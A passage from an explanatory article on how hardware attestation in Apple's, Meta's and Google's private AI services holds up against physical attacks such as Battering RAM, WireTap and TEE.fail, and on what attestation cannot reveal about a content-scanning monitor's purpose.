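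|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the older DDR4 memory | About $50 | On AMD, an altered system could pass as the original |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations, which also undermined those of NVIDIA's GPUs |

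Forgery is the worst outcome for an outsider. Reading data from a protected server reveals only what that one machine is processing, but an operator with an attestation key can sign a false statement that a server is running the declared monitor. The server could be running something else, perhaps with no protection at all, and the user's phone would still check the signature, find the right hash in the log and send the request.

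Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside these products' threat model, the set of attacks they are designed to resist. That is reasonable for their usual customers. A bank that rents servers can rely on the cloud company's physical security, and the attacks do not work over the internet. But someone checking the company that runs the servers cannot rely on that company's own security to rule out these attacks.

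#### How far the services are exposed

WhatsApp's and Google's services use AMD's SEV-SNP, and PCC on Google Cloud uses Intel's TDX, so all three companies rely at least partly on the types of protection that the researchers defeated. The researchers did not attack these services or Apple's own chips, and the companies have added other safeguards.

Bakos Lang and colleagues had considered physical attacks on WhatsApp's servers a few weeks before the research came out. They thought such attacks were infeasible as long as the log included each machine's identity, so that the app would accept only servers that Meta owned. This is a good defence against a criminal who buys a server, extracts its key and pretends to be Meta, but it doesn't protect against Meta itself, which owns the servers the app accepts.

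Apple takes physical attacks more seriously than Intel and AMD do in their threat models. It assumes that a skilled attacker might open a PCC server and extract data from it. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine, fits a tamper switch, and inspects the machine again when it arrives at the data centre. If an attacker compromises one server anyway, the anonymous routing should keep the attacker from choosing whose requests that server receives.

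These measures mainly protect Apple's users from parties other than Apple. The company designs the chip, certifies the servers, signs the software, runs the log and writes the program on the phone that checks them. It could in principle certify a key that did not belong to a genuine server. To address this concern, Apple has an outside observer monitor the inspection of new machines, and it publishes quarterly reports in which an independent auditor assesses how it prepares and checks them. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI services that run on the machines.

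The move to Google Cloud may help here, although Apple did not present it that way. Google holds the machines and Apple controls the software, so secretly altering a server might require both companies to cooperate. A forged Intel attestation would also not be enough for the most sensitive components, because the rule for them requires hardware from two independent manufacturers. Neither measure protects users if Apple approves a retargeted release, but that release would have to appear in the log.

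#### Weaknesses that need no physical access

The owner of a server also controls the ordinary software around the protected area. *SNPeek*, a framework for testing privacy applications, collects traces of how a protected program uses memory on AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers applied it to real software, including a component of the messaging app Signal, and proposed ways to reduce what the traces reveal. Apple says that for this reason it does not rely solely on the processor's protection in Google's data centres, but also holds the surrounding software to the same rules on publication and access.

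Manufacturers are still repairing faults. Google Cloud's 2026 release notes list a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware in February and one affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in April. Attestations from these processors include the firmware version, so a phone can reject a server that lacks the latest repair. Someone has to keep the phone's list of acceptable versions current, and until a repair exists, the phone can only send data to a vulnerable server or send nothing.

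Google's newest hardware still depends on AMD. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that Google had paired its first confidential AI chip with AMD processors, probably because its already audited security software does not run on Google's own processors.

Ansari compared twenty methods, including attestation, and found none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. He does not conclude that they are useless, and they may be very useful for a commercial monitor. A company that forged attestations would need engineers to tamper with the machines and then keep quiet about it, whereas changing an entry on an ordinary server may take one employee a few minutes. Attestation makes secret retargeting harder and involves more potential witnesses, but its strength depends on who else can enter the building where the servers are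 kept.

### What a sound attestation leaves open

If the hardware is genuine and nobody has tampered with it, the attestation identifies the monitor's code and, in designs that measure them, its weights. It does not show what those weights detect, so a scanner with a hidden second purpose would pass. Researchers can read the code to learn where matches are sent. This is valuable because even a classifier that responded to political leaflets could do little harm if its verdict never left the protected area. But if the declared policy allows reports of abuse to leave, a report about a leaflet could leave by the same route.

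An attestation also covers only what happens on the attested machine, not in the office that receives a report or on another server that gets a copy of the same content. Google's phones list requests to Private AI Compute in their network logs, and Apple provides a similar report on its devices. These records help a user confirm that the declared service handled her request, but they come from the operator's own software and do not rule out that the phone also sent data elsewhere.

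The WhatsApp app has every message in readable form before it encrypts a batch and sends it to be summarised. A scanner inside the app could therefore search those messages without involving an attested server. Meta does not publish the app's source code, and Bakos Lang and colleagues note that verifying its behaviour from the compiled program would take considerable work.
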